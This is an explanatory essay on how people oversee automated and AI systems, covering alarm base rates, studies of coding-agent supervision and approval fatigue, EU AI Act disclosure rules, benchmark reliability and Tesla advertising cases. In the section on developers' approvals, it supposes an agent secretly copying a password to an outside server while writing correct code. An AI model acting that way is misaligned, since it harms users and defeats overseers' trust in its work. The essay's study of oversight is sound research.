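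Operators who see the outcome of every decision adjust their estimates of a system's reliability, although these estimates tend to lag behind real changes. When failures are rare, experience can even support a false belief. Suppose a system fails once in 1,000 actions, but its overseer has read that it fails once in 10,000. The chance of seeing no failure in the first 500 actions is 61%, but it would be 95% if the false figure were true, so even a perfectly rational overseer who saw no failure would become more confident in that figure. A failure would be strong evidence against it, but only if the overseer noticed the failure. Advance information therefore matters more here than in the speed-dating experiments, where everyone saw the model's score after 20 predictions.

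### One missed conflict

*Detecting a Single Automation Failure* (Bowden, Griffiths, Strickland and Loft, 2021) tested the effect of advance information in simulated air traffic control. The automation failed only once, so participants' expectations of its reliability came from the instructions alone, not from earlier failures. Participants detected the failure better when they expected failure to be more likely.

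*Predicting Return-to-Manual Performance in Lower- and Higher-Degree Automation* (Griffiths, Bowden and colleagues, 2025) describes a later version of the task from the same laboratory. Participants accepted aircraft into a sector of airspace, handed them off as they left, and watched for *conflicts*, pairs of aircraft that would come within 5 nautical miles of each other horizontally and 1,000 feet vertically. The automation normally resolved a conflict by sending one aircraft 1,000 feet higher. When it missed one, the display still showed the automation as active. The participant then had to notice two aircraft at the same altitude on converging paths, work out how close they would come, and step in.

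On the screen, a missed conflict looks like an ordinary quiet moment, so an overseer needs a reason to look closely, and expecting the automation to fail can be that reason. The overseer still won't know in advance which aircraft are in conflict, but anyone who checks the map closely can find them, just as the students who looked closely at tissue samples could see which colour was more common.

The 2021 result supports giving overseers accurate information about when a system is at risk of failing, but it doesn't support making every warning as pessimistic as possible. An overseer who always expects failure has no reason to look harder at one time than another. Checking every pair of aircraft all day would also add the automation's work to the controller's own, and Griffiths and colleagues found that participants resolved fewer of the conflicts the automation missed when their workload or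 fatigue was above their own average.

In an older, less encouraging experiment, Bagheri and Jamieson (2004) had people do three tasks at once, including monitoring gauges that usually reset themselves. They told participants that this automation's reliability depended on the context and was either "slightly under 100%" or "slightly above 50%". According to *Not all information is equal* (Du, Huang and Yang, 2019), the information brought no apparent benefit to trust or performance. But Bagheri and Jamieson compared their participants with those of an earlier study, so other differences between the studies could have hidden an effect.

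Trust ratings don't reliably predict who will notice a failure. In Griffiths and colleagues' 2025 study of 204 students, participants resolved more of the conflicts the automation missed when they trusted it more than they usually did. In the team's previous study, rising trust had made people slower to respond. The automation in the 2025 study missed six of 30 conflicts, so participants had some chance to learn how it failed, unlike people who encounter only one failure.

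The design of the automation matters too. Half of the students used a simpler version that highlighted converging aircraft and left the decision to them. They resolved the conflicts it missed faster than students whose automation normally acted by itself. *The Impact of Lower Degree Automation Reliability on Higher Degree Automation Failure* (2025), a follow-up with 192 participants and a single failure, found that when operators have both kinds of help, the simpler aid can help if the more powerful one fails but can do harm if both fail.

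### Which figure an overseer needs

An alarm can be as accurate as its maker advertises and still be wrong most of the times it sounds. Suppose that danger is present in 5% of cases, and that the alarm detects 90% of dangerous events and stays silent in 90% of safe cases. The table shows the expected results for 1,000 cases.

| | Dangerous | Safe | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alarm sounds | 45 | 95 | 140 |
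| Alarm stays silent | 5 | 855 | 860 |
| Total | 50 | 950 | 1,000 |

The overall accuracy of 90% doesn't show that alarms are much less dependable than silence. Only 45 of the 140 alarms (32%) are real, while only five of the 860 silent cases (0.6%) are dangerous. An overseer who expects nine alarms in ten to be real will think the device is broken and may begin to ignore it.

The 90% figures are the *hit rate*, the share of dangerous cases in which the alarm sounds, and the *correct rejection rate*, the share of safe cases in which it stays silent. An overseer who hears an alarm needs the *positive predictive value*, the share of alarms that are real:

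positive predictive value = real alarms / (real alarms + false alarms)

An alarm's *positive predictive value* is the share of its warnings that are correct, and its *negative predictive value* is the share of its silences that are correct. Both depend on how common danger is, called the *base rate*. An alarm that is right 79% of the time it sounds when danger is present in 30% of cases would be right only 8% of the time if danger were present in 1%. A provider can measure hit and correct rejection rates in a laboratory, but the deployer has to supply the base rate.

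Du and colleagues tested which of these figures helps people most. Sixty university students used a joystick to keep a drifting circle centred, simulating the steering of a swarm of drones, and also had to report whether a person appeared in any of four photographs from the drones. The circle and the photographs were on separate displays, and the students could see only one at a time. An automatic detector announced "Danger" when it recognised a person and otherwise stayed silent. The students could rely on the detector without checking or switch displays to look at the photographs themselves.

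Each student did 50 trials with a less reliable detector and 50 with a more reliable one, and learned how they had done after every trial. One group knew each detector's overall accuracy, another its predictive values, and the third its hit and correct rejection rates. All the students had practised calculating their group's measures from an example. In the table, the first number in each pair is for the less reliable detector.

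| Information | Values | Silent trials left unchecked | Total score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Overall accuracy | 74% / 90% | 47% / 80% | 10.6 / 12.2 |
| Predictive values | Alerts right 54% / 78%, silences right 92% / 97% | 84% / 91% | 11.0 / 12.2 |
| Hit and correct rejection rates | Threats detected 87% / 93%, safe scenes left silent 69% / 89% | 38% / 60% | 9.9 / 11.4 |

People who knew the hit and correct rejection rates scored significantly lower than either of the other groups. They left the steering task more often to check scenes the detector had passed as safe. The groups did not differ significantly in how accurately they detected threats, so the extra checking lowered scores without a clear benefit. Trust in the detector also did not differ significantly between the groups.

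Du and colleagues' explanation is that a person must combine the hit rate with the base rate to work out how likely an alarm is to be real, and people find this hard. In their example, an airport scanner correctly classifies 95% of threats and 95% of harmless bags. If one bag in 100 contains a threat, only 16% of the scanner's alarms are real. Their students also had to guess the base rate, which was 30%, so the experiment doesn't show how well people would use hit rates if they knew how common threats were.

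The researchers call the behaviour of the predictive-value group the most appropriate, but their standard for this is questionable. They reason that if silence is right 92% of the time, an operator should check about eight silent scenes in 100. But the operator doesn't know which eight contain a threat. Checking eight at random would find fewer than one of the missed threats on average. If all silences look alike, it makes sense to check either all of them or none, depending on the stakes:

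check if chance of a missed threat × loss prevented > cost of checking

When the less reliable detector was silent, a threat was present in two of 26 trials. Checking those trials was therefore worthwhile only if the loss from a missed threat was more than 13 times the loss from a check. For the more reliable detector, it had to be more than 32 times. A missed threat lost at most five points in the experiment, so it was sensible not to check when either detector was silent.

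Someone who supervises software that can delete a company's customer records faces very different stakes. Accurate predictive values could lead that person to check less, as they did in the experiment, even though the possible loss is large enough to justify checking more. In the earlier example, the alarm misses one dangerous event in ten even though its negative predictive value is 99.4%. An overseer needs the predictive values to decide how to respond to each alarm or silence, and the hit rate to know what share of failures they will find only by checking for themselves.

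### How people supervise coding agents

An *AI agent* is an AI system that can use tools to take actions, such as running commands or sending messages. Many coding agents ask for permission before some actions, so their users oversee them many times a day. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) examined how users of the company's coding agent, Claude Code, supervise it differently as they gain experience.

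Users with fewer than 50 sessions let the agent run without any manual approval in about 20% of sessions, compared with over 40% for users with 750 sessions. More experienced users also interrupted the agent more often, in around 9% of turns, compared with 5% for users with around 10 sessions. A turn lasts from when the agent starts working until it stops.

Anthropic interprets this as a change of strategy: people stop approving each step and instead watch for trouble. That is plausible, but interruptions don't show that people catch the errors. People most often interrupted to supply missing context or a correction (32%), and next most often because the agent was slow, stuck or doing too much (17%). Users who no longer approve each step also have fewer natural points at which to redirect the agent, so they would have to interrupt more often even if they paid no more attention. People who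 keep using a product for 750 sessions may also have differed from other users from the start.

Anthropic also looked at agents that other companies had built on its models. Humans were involved in some way in 87% of actions on the simplest tasks but only 67% on highly complex ones. Approving every step becomes less practical as the number of steps grows, so the tasks where mistakes are hardest for a person to see can get the least supervision.

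Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) describes a later experiment that measured detection directly. In it, 1,053 paid testers worked on coding tasks, and partway through each session the text of one permission request was replaced with a clearly dangerous command. Of these testers, 143 (13.6%) refused it. Testers refused about 17% of the commands that came early in a session and about 5% of those that came after 50 or more requests. An automatic classifier blocked 89% of the same commands.

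The testers knew they were in a study but not that it concerned dangerous commands. None of their own files were at risk in the test environment, so people may be more careful in real work. Testers who clicked through requests quickly may also have been more likely to reach 50 requests, which would make the decline look steeper than it was for any one person. Anthropic, which sells the product, published the figures to support making the classifier the default.

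Even so, the human check added little to the automatic one. The classifier missed 116 of the commands, and people refused only six of these. If people had been as likely to refuse these as any other command, they would have refused about 16.

Outside the experiment, users approve 97% of the agent's permission requests but reject 39% of the plans it presents for approval. The high approval rate alone doesn't prove that users are careless, since nearly all the requests may be safe. Users can compare a plan with what they wanted, but a single command may mean little to them without the context of the task.

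### Warnings that reach the overseer but not the decision

Some overseers of agents know in advance that they can't rely on what they see. In *Looks Fine to Me* (Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues, 2026), 36 people completed six short programming tasks with a coding agent. Before handing in each piece of code, they had to run a set of automatic checks. They were told in the instructions that these checks covered only basic functions and did not guarantee that the code met every requirement.

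The agent's code was correct in two of the tasks. In another two, it contained an error that made the checks fail. In the remaining two, it contained a *silent defect*, an error that the checks did not detect. Participants fixed 28 of the 71 silent defects for which the outcome was known (39%). When they missed one, they rated their confidence in the code at 4 or 5 out of 5 in 79% of cases.

The instruction was true, but like the warning under a chat box, it didn't identify which tasks had defects or what kind to look for. It may have helped somewhat, but everyone received it, so there was no group without it for comparison. Dhanorkar (2026), in *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice*, found that some developers treat passing tests as a guarantee that an agent's code is correct, the habit the instruction was meant to prevent.

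Visible failures made people more alert, but apparently not for long. Participants fixed 12 of 24 silent defects that came straight after a task with failed checks, but 1 of 11 when one faultless task came in between. The second figure comes from only six people, and the tasks varied greatly in difficulty, although the difference remained significant after the researchers adjusted for difficulty. If alertness fades that quickly, remembering one failure will do little to help an overseer who meets the next one months later.

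Participants fixed 28% of the silent defects in the first half of the session and 51% in the second. Between the halves, they saw how their first three solutions had performed. They may have learned from this feedback what they had not learned from the warning, but they had also had more practice. Their confidence hardly changed. Advanced programmers fixed 57% of the silent defects, while beginners fixed 17%.

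Knowing about the dangers of agents in general doesn't seem to make people careful either. In *From Delegation to Action Approval*, Wu, Wermke and colleagues (2026) surveyed 203 developers who use coding agents, and 64% said they often approved at least one type of action, such as running destructive commands or reading files that contain passwords, without close review. The share was 70% among developers who knew of security or privacy problems involving agents, and 43% among those who reported none.

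The gap remained after Wu and colleagues adjusted for how often and how long people had used agents, since heavy users might both hear of more incidents and approve more actions. The gap is still a correlation, and bad news about agents is unlikely to make people careless. In *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026), a study of how software practitioners make permission decisions, one participant reported that "horror stories" about agents had made them more cautious. Perhaps people who grant agents more freedom take more interest in such stories but have no practical way to act on them.

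Developers who carefully reviewed an agent's code were not significantly less likely to approve its actions without close review. Among Wu and colleagues' respondents, 61% of those who carefully reviewed most or all of the code often approved some type of action without close review, compared with 67% of the rest. A review of the finished code can miss what the agent did while writing it. For example, an agent could copy a password to an outside server and still write a faultless program. However, developers who inspected line-by-line lists of changes were less likely to approve four of the seven types of action, including destructive commands, without close review.

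Showing overseers everything an agent did is not enough to ensure they catch its errors. In *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* (2026), people who reviewed a long record of an agent's steps, with summaries in between, missed small errors that had large effects.

### Where to look among a thousand actions

A limitation disclosure can help an overseer who can't check everything choose which actions to check. Suppose an agent takes 1,000 actions, ten of them bad, and its overseer has time to check 200 and recognises 80% of the bad actions they check. If the overseer picks the 200 at random, they will check two bad actions and catch 1.6 on average. If a disclosure instead points them to 200 actions that include six of the bad ones, they will catch 4.8 on average.

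The number caught is the product of three things:

bad actions caught = bad actions × share of them checked × chance of recognising one

The disclosure triples the second term, from 20% to 60%, with no extra work. A general warning might raise the third term by making the overseer more attentive, but not above 100%. Even an overseer who recognized every bad action they reviewed would catch only two in a random sample of 200.

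The 80% in this example may be far too optimistic. Anthropic measured 13.6% among its testers. At that rate, an overseer who approved or refused all 1,000 actions one by one would catch only 1.4 of the ten, while an overseer who recognises 80% would catch 1.6 by checking a random 200. Asking for approval only for actions that deserve thought could therefore be safer than asking every time, but only if people look harder at the requests that remain.

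None of these studies of agents compared overseers who were given accurate information about where the agent was likely to fail with overseers who were not. The idea that this information would help is an inference from simulated air traffic control. It has some support from the classification experiments in which notes on specific weaknesses improved people's decisions.

The result may not fully apply to overseers of AI agents. An aircraft conflict follows a fixed rule, and Griffiths and colleagues' students had trained to recognise one. Whether a command that deletes a folder is a mistake depends on what the folder holds and what the user wanted. Even if a disclosure directed an overseer to the mistaken command, the overseer could still approve it, as many of Dissanayake and colleagues' participants did with code they could see. An agent's weak points may also change when the provider updates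 the model, whereas the controllers' instructions had to stay accurate for only one session.

A disclosure can also draw attention away from the failures it leaves out, as with the unflagged mistakes in the income-prediction experiment. In the example, four of the ten bad actions are among the 800 that the disclosure does not mention, so an overseer who checks only the actions it mentions will never see those four.

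An overseer can guard against this by reserving some checks for actions that the disclosure doesn't cover. If 160 of the 200 checks go to the listed actions and 40 to a random sample of the rest, the expected number of bad actions caught falls from 4.8 to 4.0. In return, the overseer has a small chance of discovering a kind of failure that nobody had listed. At this rate, the random checks would find one unlisted bad action in about every 6,000 actions. A deployer with many overseers would find such failures sooner by pooling their results.

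## What providers must and do tell the people who deploy AI

An overseer who can check only 200 of an agent's 1,000 actions needs to know where the agent tends to fail. The provider usually knows this best because it has tested the system, while the deployer may have seen little more than a demonstration. The European Union's AI Act will require some providers to share this knowledge. Articles 13 to 15 cover how well a system works and how people can supervise it, while Article 50 is mostly about disclosing that AI is involved.

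These three articles apply only to *high-risk* systems, a category that covers AI used in fields such as hiring, education, migration and access to essential services, and AI built into products that safety law already regulates. *Automation Bias in the AI Act* (Laux and Ruschemeier, 2025) cites a European Commission assessment that 5–15% of AI systems on the EU market are high-risk, so the providers of most AI tools will not have to meet these requirements.

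### Instructions for use

Each high-risk system must come with *instructions for use* written for deployers. The European Commission's *Article 13*, the current official text, lists the minimum contents. The table shows the main ones, with invented examples for a tool that ranks job applications.

| Required information | Example |
|---|---|
| Intended purpose | Ranking applications for office jobs |
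| Expected accuracy and how the provider measured it | Agrees with experienced recruiters on 88% of applications |
| Known circumstances that affect accuracy | Less accurate on scanned documents |
| Risks from normal use or foreseeable misuse | Qualified people lose out if recruiters never read low-ranked applications |
| Accuracy for particular groups, when appropriate | 79% for applicants over 55 |
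| Oversight measures | Recruiters can see the reasons for a ranking and overturn it |
| Planned changes and maintenance | Yearly retraining |

A recruiter can act on the warning about scanned documents, because anyone can see that a document is a scan. The 88% figure doesn't help the recruiter decide which rankings to check.

The European Commission's *Article 15* adds that accuracy must be appropriate and stay consistent throughout the system's life. Providers must declare both the level of accuracy and the measure they used. The article doesn't set a minimum or specify a measure, so a provider could declare a figure that is true but of little use to an overseer, such as the 90% accuracy of the alarm that was wrong most times it sounded.

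Article 13 also requires, where applicable, information that helps deployers interpret the system's output. For such an alarm, the provider could state that 8% of alarms are correct if danger is present in 1% of cases, 32% if it is present in 5%, and 69% if it is present in 20%. Each deployer could then use the figure that best matches how common danger is at its site.

The list requires providers to describe the oversight measures but doesn't expressly require them to report how often overseers catch the system's mistakes. An approval button can look reassuring in a manual even if people seldom use it to stop a dangerous command, as happened in Anthropic's experiment with its coding agent.

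None of these duties applies yet. The AI Act's general date of application was 2 August 2026, but an amendment, the Digital Omnibus on AI, took effect six days earlier, according to National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026). The amendment postponed the high-risk rules to 2 December 2027 for stand-alone systems, such as those used in hiring, and to 2 August 2028 for AI built into regulated products. There is also a grace period for systems already on the market, according to *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published*, by the law firm Cuatrecasas.

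One reason for the delay is that the technical standards are late. Providers that follow the official standards can presume that they comply with the law. According to *AI Act* (2025), a briefing by the European Parliament's research service updated in October 2026, the two standards bodies missed deadlines in April and August 2025. By October 2026 they had published only one standard, on how providers manage quality. Providers preparing their instructions still have no official standard for measuring and declaring accuracy.

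### Awareness of automation bias

The European Commission's *Article 14* requires providers to supply a high-risk system in a way that lets overseers understand its capacities and limitations, notice when it malfunctions, interpret its output, override it and stop it. Providers must also enable overseers "to remain aware" of *automation bias*, which the law describes as a tendency to rely or over-rely on a system's output automatically.

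Laux and Ruschemeier believe this is the first EU law to name a cognitive bias. They see a considerable risk that providers will treat the duty as met once they have told overseers that automation bias exists. Such a notice would be another general warning, and in experiments general warnings helped mainly when people could check the answer themselves. Laux and Ruschemeier argue that the law should instead require measures that make automation bias less likely.

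That would be hard to enforce, because proving that an overseer relied too much on a system usually requires knowing the right decision. If a recruiter rejects an applicant because the system ranked them low, nobody may ever learn how the applicant would have done in the job.

Responsibility is also split awkwardly between the provider and the deployer. The provider controls the interface and the instructions, while the deployer controls the overseers' workload, fatigue, training and accountability for mistakes, all of which can affect automation bias. The deployer must appoint competent overseers, but the provider must make them aware of the bias. Laux and Ruschemeier want the future standards to refer to current research on automation bias and to hold both provider and deployer accountable.

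Laux and Ruschemeier also warn of overcorrection. A provider that worries only about over-reliance could fill its product with warnings that the output may be wrong, and overseers might then reject good recommendations. The provider would comply with the law, but the extra mistakes would harm the deployer and the people affected by the decisions. They concede that lawmakers may have preferred this kind of error, since it at least leaves people in control.

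### A true score that can mislead

Even an accurate, up-to-date score can mislead a deployer. *Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues, 2026) tested 18 models on 544 questions that most people find easy, such as how many coffee mugs in a picture have no steam rising from them. The questions came in 136 families, each with an original question and three close variants, such as versions with different names or a different layout.

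The researchers put every question to each model six times. They calculated how often a single answer was right, and how often a model would pass a family of four questions, which required answering each question four times and getting all 16 answers right.

| Model | Single answers right | Families with all 16 answers right |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 97.8% | 92.4% |
| GPT-6.2 Sol | 97.3% | 86.9% |
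| Gemini 4 Neon | 96.8% | 85.8% |
| GPT-6 Astra | 96.8% | 83.4% |
| Gemini 4 Carbon | 95.6% | 80.5% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 91.2% | 63.0% |

The five best models averaged about 97% on single answers and 86% on whole families. Both figures are correct, but each can mislead a deployer. One who reads "97%" may build a process that needs many correct answers in a row and be surprised by how often it fails, while one who reads "86%" may think that one answer in seven is wrong.

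The higher standard was bound to lower scores. A model with a 97% chance of getting each answer right would get all 16 right only 61% of the time if its errors were independent. The best models did much better than that because their errors cluster. Across the 18 models, roughly half of the shortfall on whole families came from questions that a model got wrong all six times, and the other half from questions that it got right only some of the time.

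Whether a tool's errors follow a pattern matters more to a deployer than its accuracy score. Suppose two tools each read 100 types of form and are right 95% of the time. One always fails on the same five types, while the other fails at random, one time in 20, on every type. If the provider lists the five types, the deployer can have staff handle those and trust the first tool with the rest. A list wouldn't help with the second tool, but running it twice and comparing the results would expose most of its errors.

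GPT-6.2 Astra resembles the first tool. It was right on 97.8% of single tries, and its chance of at least one correct answer in four tries was only slightly higher, at 97.9%. Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite, a small and fast model, made more of the second kind of error. Its chance of a correct answer rose from 68.7% with one try to 83.6% with four.

These percentages don't estimate how often the models fail in ordinary work, because Kelly and colleagues picked questions that had made at least one model fail and dropped those that fewer than three of four people could answer. On the original questions that remained, a single person was right 90.8% of the time, less often than the best models on a single try.

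### What a system card would have to add

When developers release a large model, they often publish a *system card*, which reports how the model did in tests of its abilities and safety. For many deployers, it is the closest thing to instructions for use. But a system card describes a general-purpose model, and a deployer needs to know how the model will do at a particular job. Kelly and colleagues' results show how much a single headline score can leave out.

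| What a deployer needs to know | Example from Kelly and colleagues |
|---|---|
| Which tasks | Gemini 4 Carbon got all 16 answers right in 97.5% of mathematical and algorithmic families, but 69.9% of those about pictures |
| Which version | Claude Fable 5.1 passed 49.7% of all families, and Fable 5.2 passed 73.7% |
| Which settings | With less reasoning, Gemini 4 Carbon's mathematical and algorithmic score fell from 97.5% to 55.1% |
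| How often it fails | Claude Opus 5.5 trailed GPT-6.2 Astra by 6.6 points on single answers and 29.4 points on whole families |
| What failure looks like | In 40% of the cases where a model failed a question, its answer was off by one or had a single wrong element |

Deployers can easily overlook the settings behind a reported score. Kelly and colleagues ranked each model by its score at the highest reasoning setting they tested. More reasoning usually costs more, so a deployer that chooses a cheaper setting may not get the accuracy it read about. The size of the loss depends on the task. For Gemini 4 Carbon, less reasoning lowered the score on pictures only slightly, from 69.9% to 66.8%.

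Deployers can't safely guess a model's weak points from what they find hard themselves. In the study, the question types that people found easier tended to be harder for the models (a correlation of −0.64). People were least accurate on logical deduction, which the models almost always got right, but the models struggled with counting objects and reading text in images. A manager who has watched a model solve a logic puzzle has little reason to expect it to miscount objects.

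A description of what failure looks like would also help overseers, since a count that is off by one looks as plausible as the right count. Some wrong answers are hedged, though. Anthropic's models expressed doubt or offered alternatives in 39% of their failures, compared with 14% for Google's models and 7% for OpenAI's. Kelly and colleagues didn't check how often the models hedged when they were right, so overseers can't yet treat hedging as a sign of error. A language model labeled both the hedging and the causes of failure, and a second model agreed with it about the cause in 84% of cases.

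A provider can't test every use its customers have in mind, so deployers also need to run their own tests. But small tests can't rule out rare failures. If a deployer tries 100 typical cases and finds no errors, the true error rate could still be as high as about 3%.

### "Autopilot" and "Full Self-Driving"

Nearly all users see a product's name, though few may open its system card. California's Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV), which licenses carmakers and dealers, treated "Autopilot" and "Full Self-Driving Capability", the names Tesla used to advertise driver-assistance features, as claims about what its cars could do. Tesla's marketing also described a system designed to make trips "with no action required by the person in the driver's seat". According to the DMV's *DMV Finds Tesla Violated California State Law* (2025), the cars could not drive themselves when Tesla made these claims,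 and still could not in December 2025.

Tesla argued that the DMV had known about the names since 2014 and 2016 and had implicitly approved them, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Tesla's response to the DMV's false-advertising allegations* (2023). It also claimed that the case violated its right to free speech. After a five-day hearing in July 2025, an administrative law judge sided with the DMV. Electrek (2026), a news site about electric vehicles, quotes the judge's finding that Tesla's naming followed a tradition of "intentionally using ambiguity to mislead consumers".

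The judge proposed suspending Tesla's licences to make and sell cars in California for 30 days. In December 2025, the DMV adopted the findings but softened the penalty. It put the manufacturing suspension on hold permanently and gave Tesla 60 days to deal with the name "Autopilot" before the dealer suspension would begin. Tesla had already changed the other name to "Full Self-Driving (Supervised)". It avoided the suspension by dropping "Autopilot" from its California marketing, as the DMV announced in *Tesla Takes Corrective Action to Avoid DMV Suspension* (2026). Tesla has nonetheless sued to overturn the finding, claiming that the DMV "wrongfully and baselessly" labelled it a false advertiser, according to Electrek's *Tesla sues California DMV to reverse 'Full Self-Driving' false advertising ruling*.

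The DMV's case was about misleading advertising, and its announcements do not address whether the names made drivers watch the road less. The simulator experiment with cruise control gives some reason for concern, since drivers who had read an idealised description prepared for a problem only after they had experienced it once. Adding "(Supervised)" corrects the suggestion that the car needs no driver, but drivers still have to learn from the manual or from experience when they are likely to need to intervene.

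### Unread documents and shifted blame

There seems to be little direct evidence on whether deployers read or act on the documents providers give them. The evidence on individuals is not encouraging. Participants in the email study looked at its introductions for about 15 seconds, and drivers who had read the manual for their cruise control forgot the limits they didn't encounter. An organisation could do better by paying someone to read the instructions and turn them into training or on-screen notes beside the relevant cases.

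A lawsuit by Tesla buyers in California shows how hard it can be to prove who saw a statement. The buyers say Tesla falsely claimed on its website that cars sold since October 2016 had the hardware needed for full self-driving. A district judge let thousands of them sue together because they had probably come across the claim. Claims Journal's *Appeals Court Blocks Class Actions Over Tesla's Self-Driving Claims* (2026) reports that a federal appeals court threw out that order in October 2026 because the plaintiffs could not show that every buyer had seen the claim. The court did not decide whether the claim was false, and the drivers have asked the full court to reconsider, according to Law360's *Tesla Drivers Urge Full 9th Circ. To Save False Ad Class*. If it is uncertain how many buyers saw a selling point on the company's website, a provider can hardly assume that overseers have seen a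 limitation in the middle of a manual.

Documents also go out of date. Anyone who still relied on Claude Fable 5.1's score after moving to version 5.2 would have underrated the new model, and an update that makes a model worse at some task would leave its users overconfident. The deployer may not choose the change. While Kelly and colleagues were preparing their study, Google retired Gemini 3.5 Flash and redirected its requests to Gemini 3.6 Flash. Article 13 covers changes that the provider has planned, but an overseer also needs to know when a change has happened and which of the listed weaknesses still apply.

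The strongest argument for fuller disclosure may be that it settles who was responsible for what, even if few overseers read it. Suppose the recruitment tool wrongly rejects a scanned application. If the provider knew about this weakness and didn't disclose it, the provider is largely at fault. If the instructions warned against using scans, the deployer has more to answer for, because *Article 26* (artificialintelligenceact.eu) requires it to use the system according to the instructions. Without a written record, each could claim that the other should have known.

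The same rule gives providers a reason to list every failure they can think of. Article 13 requires instructions to be both concise and complete, but a provider that fears blame will care more about completeness. A longer list protects the provider better, but it can help the overseer less. For the overseer with time for 200 checks, a disclosure that pointed to 200 of the agent's actions raised the expected catch from 1.6 of the ten bad actions to 4.8. If the provider instead names 800 actions as risky, including all ten bad ones, the overseer can check only a quarter of them. If they still recognise 80% of the bad actions they check, they catch 2.0 on average.

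A deployer that bought the system to save time is unlikely to follow an instruction to verify every output, but the provider can cite that instruction after any failure.
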